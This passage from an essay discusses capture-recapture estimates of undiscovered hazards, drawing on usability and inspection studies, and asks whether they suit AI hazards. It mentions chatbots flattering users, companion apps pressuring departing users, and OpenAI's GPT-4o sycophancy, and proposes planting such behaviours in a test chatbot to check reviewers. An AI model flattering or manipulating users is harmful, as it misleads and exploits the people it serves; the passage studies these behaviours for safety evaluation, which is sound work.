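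The estimated number of undiscovered problems can depend heavily on the choice of model. In one of Nielsen and Landauer's studies, 15 people tested an office suite and ran into 145 problems, 76 of which affected only one person. Nielsen and Landauer's model estimated that 21 problems were still to be found, for a total of 166. The simplest form of Mh-JK gives an estimate of 71 still to be found (76 × 14/15).

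Mh-JK still can't detect a blind spot that all reviewers share. For the two teams that found 36 hazards, 18 of them on only one list, it estimates a total of 45, whether the product has 40 hazards or 60. The best model in an earlier evaluation also sometimes produced extremely inaccurate estimates, which *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* warns could discourage people from using it. *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* (Thelin, Petersson and Runeson, 2002) recommends giving a range instead of a single number. A range shows the uncertainty due to chance, but not the possibility that the model's assumptions are wrong.

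Ahrefors and colleagues also concluded that researchers had mostly evaluated these methods and that the field needed more experience applying them. After ten years of research, it was still unclear how well the methods helped real companies decide when to stop.

### Four people watching the same videos

Even if similar teams tend to see the same things, their lists often differ. In Jacobsen, Hertzum and John's *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, four evaluators separately watched the same four videos of people using a piece of software. Together they found 93 problems, but only 20% were on all four lists, and 46% were on just one.

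In *The evaluator effect*, Hertzum and Jacobsen then reviewed 11 studies of three common methods. Evaluators who used the same method on the same product found markedly different problems, whether the evaluators were beginners or experienced and whether the problems were severe or cosmetic. Agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%, according to *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*, by the research company MeasuringU. Another MeasuringU article, *Is What You See What You Get?*, puts average agreement at about 17% when researchers place few controls on how the evaluators work.

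Agreement here means the share of hazards on two people's combined list that both people named. For the teams with 30 and 24 hazards, it was 18 out of 36, or 50%. With 17% agreement, they would have shared only eight hazards, and the estimated total would have been 90.

The evaluator effect suggests that one reviewer, or even one team, is rarely enough. But evaluators who report different problems can still share blind spots. Four people can disagree about most of what they see in a video while all of them ignore what the user does after the recording stops. Some problems that only one person reported may also be false alarms, which would make the estimated total too high.

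The estimate also depends heavily on who decides whether two people have described the same problem. MeasuringU's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* compares several studies and notes that only one defined how it made these decisions. Suppose a strict judge finds 12 matches between the lists of 30 and 24 hazards, and a lenient judge finds 22. The strict judge's count implies that 18 hazards remain unfound, and the lenient judge's count implies that about one does.

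### Would this work for AI hazards?

It is unclear whether anyone has applied these estimators to AI hazards, but the STPA and FMEA lists for a car's automatic brakes give a rough idea of what could happen if someone did. The lists have 22 and 19 hazards, with 11 in common, so capture-recapture estimates a total of 38, eight more than the analysts found. But neither list included any human errors, and if neither analyst could have found them, the estimate leaves them out too.

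The method also suits AI hazards less well than fish or software faults. Biologists assume that few fish enter or leave the lake between catches, but a chatbot can gain new hazards with every update or new group of users. Deciding what counts as one hazard is hard too. The six kinds of pressure that companion apps put on departing users could be counted as one hazard or six, which changes the total.

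Many existing studies can't support such an estimate because of how they collected their data. In a survey where every expert rates the same 24 risks, the overlap between experts is complete by design, so it can't be used to estimate how many risks they missed. The method needs lists that people wrote separately, before seeing each other's.

Even with good data, a small overlap between two teams' findings deserves more trust than a large one. A company has good reason to keep looking when two careful teams find few of the same hazards. But if the teams agree on almost everything, it should ask whether they are really different before it decides to stop.

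### Checks that a team can make

A company can learn more from the overlap by choosing teams that are able to notice different things. Two groups of engineers from different offices are probably less useful than one group of engineers and one of people who have used the app every evening for months. The teams should work separately until both lists are finished. Their lists will probably overlap less, which may make the estimated total too high, but each team has a better chance of finding hazards the other misses.

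The company should also record who found each hazard, how they found it and what words they used, before anyone merges the lists. It can then have two people match the entries separately and see how far their estimates differ. It can check which hazards the list would lose without a particular person. If all five hazards involving dependence came from one former user, the company has probably missed others of that kind and should talk to more former users.

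A more direct test would be to plant hazards, as software researchers plant faults. Someone outside the team could instruct a test version of the chatbot to make users feel guilty for leaving, or to agree with them more as a conversation goes on, and see whether the team notices. If the team finds only three of ten planted behaviours, it has little reason to trust its own list. Finding all ten would be less informative, because the test can include only behaviours that someone has already thought of.

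After release, the company can compare its original list with incidents and complaints. If users report 50 different problems in the first six months and 35 were on the list, the list covered 70% of the reported problems. But people rarely report flattery or a tactic they enjoyed, so the company should also ask users who never complained.

For each reported problem, the company should note whether the team had missed it, described it too vaguely to test, failed to test it or dismissed the results. Capture-recapture can't distinguish these cases because it counts a hazard as found once it is on a list. Even a perfect estimate of how many hazards were unnamed would not have helped OpenAI with the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI had already named sycophancy but had not tested for it.
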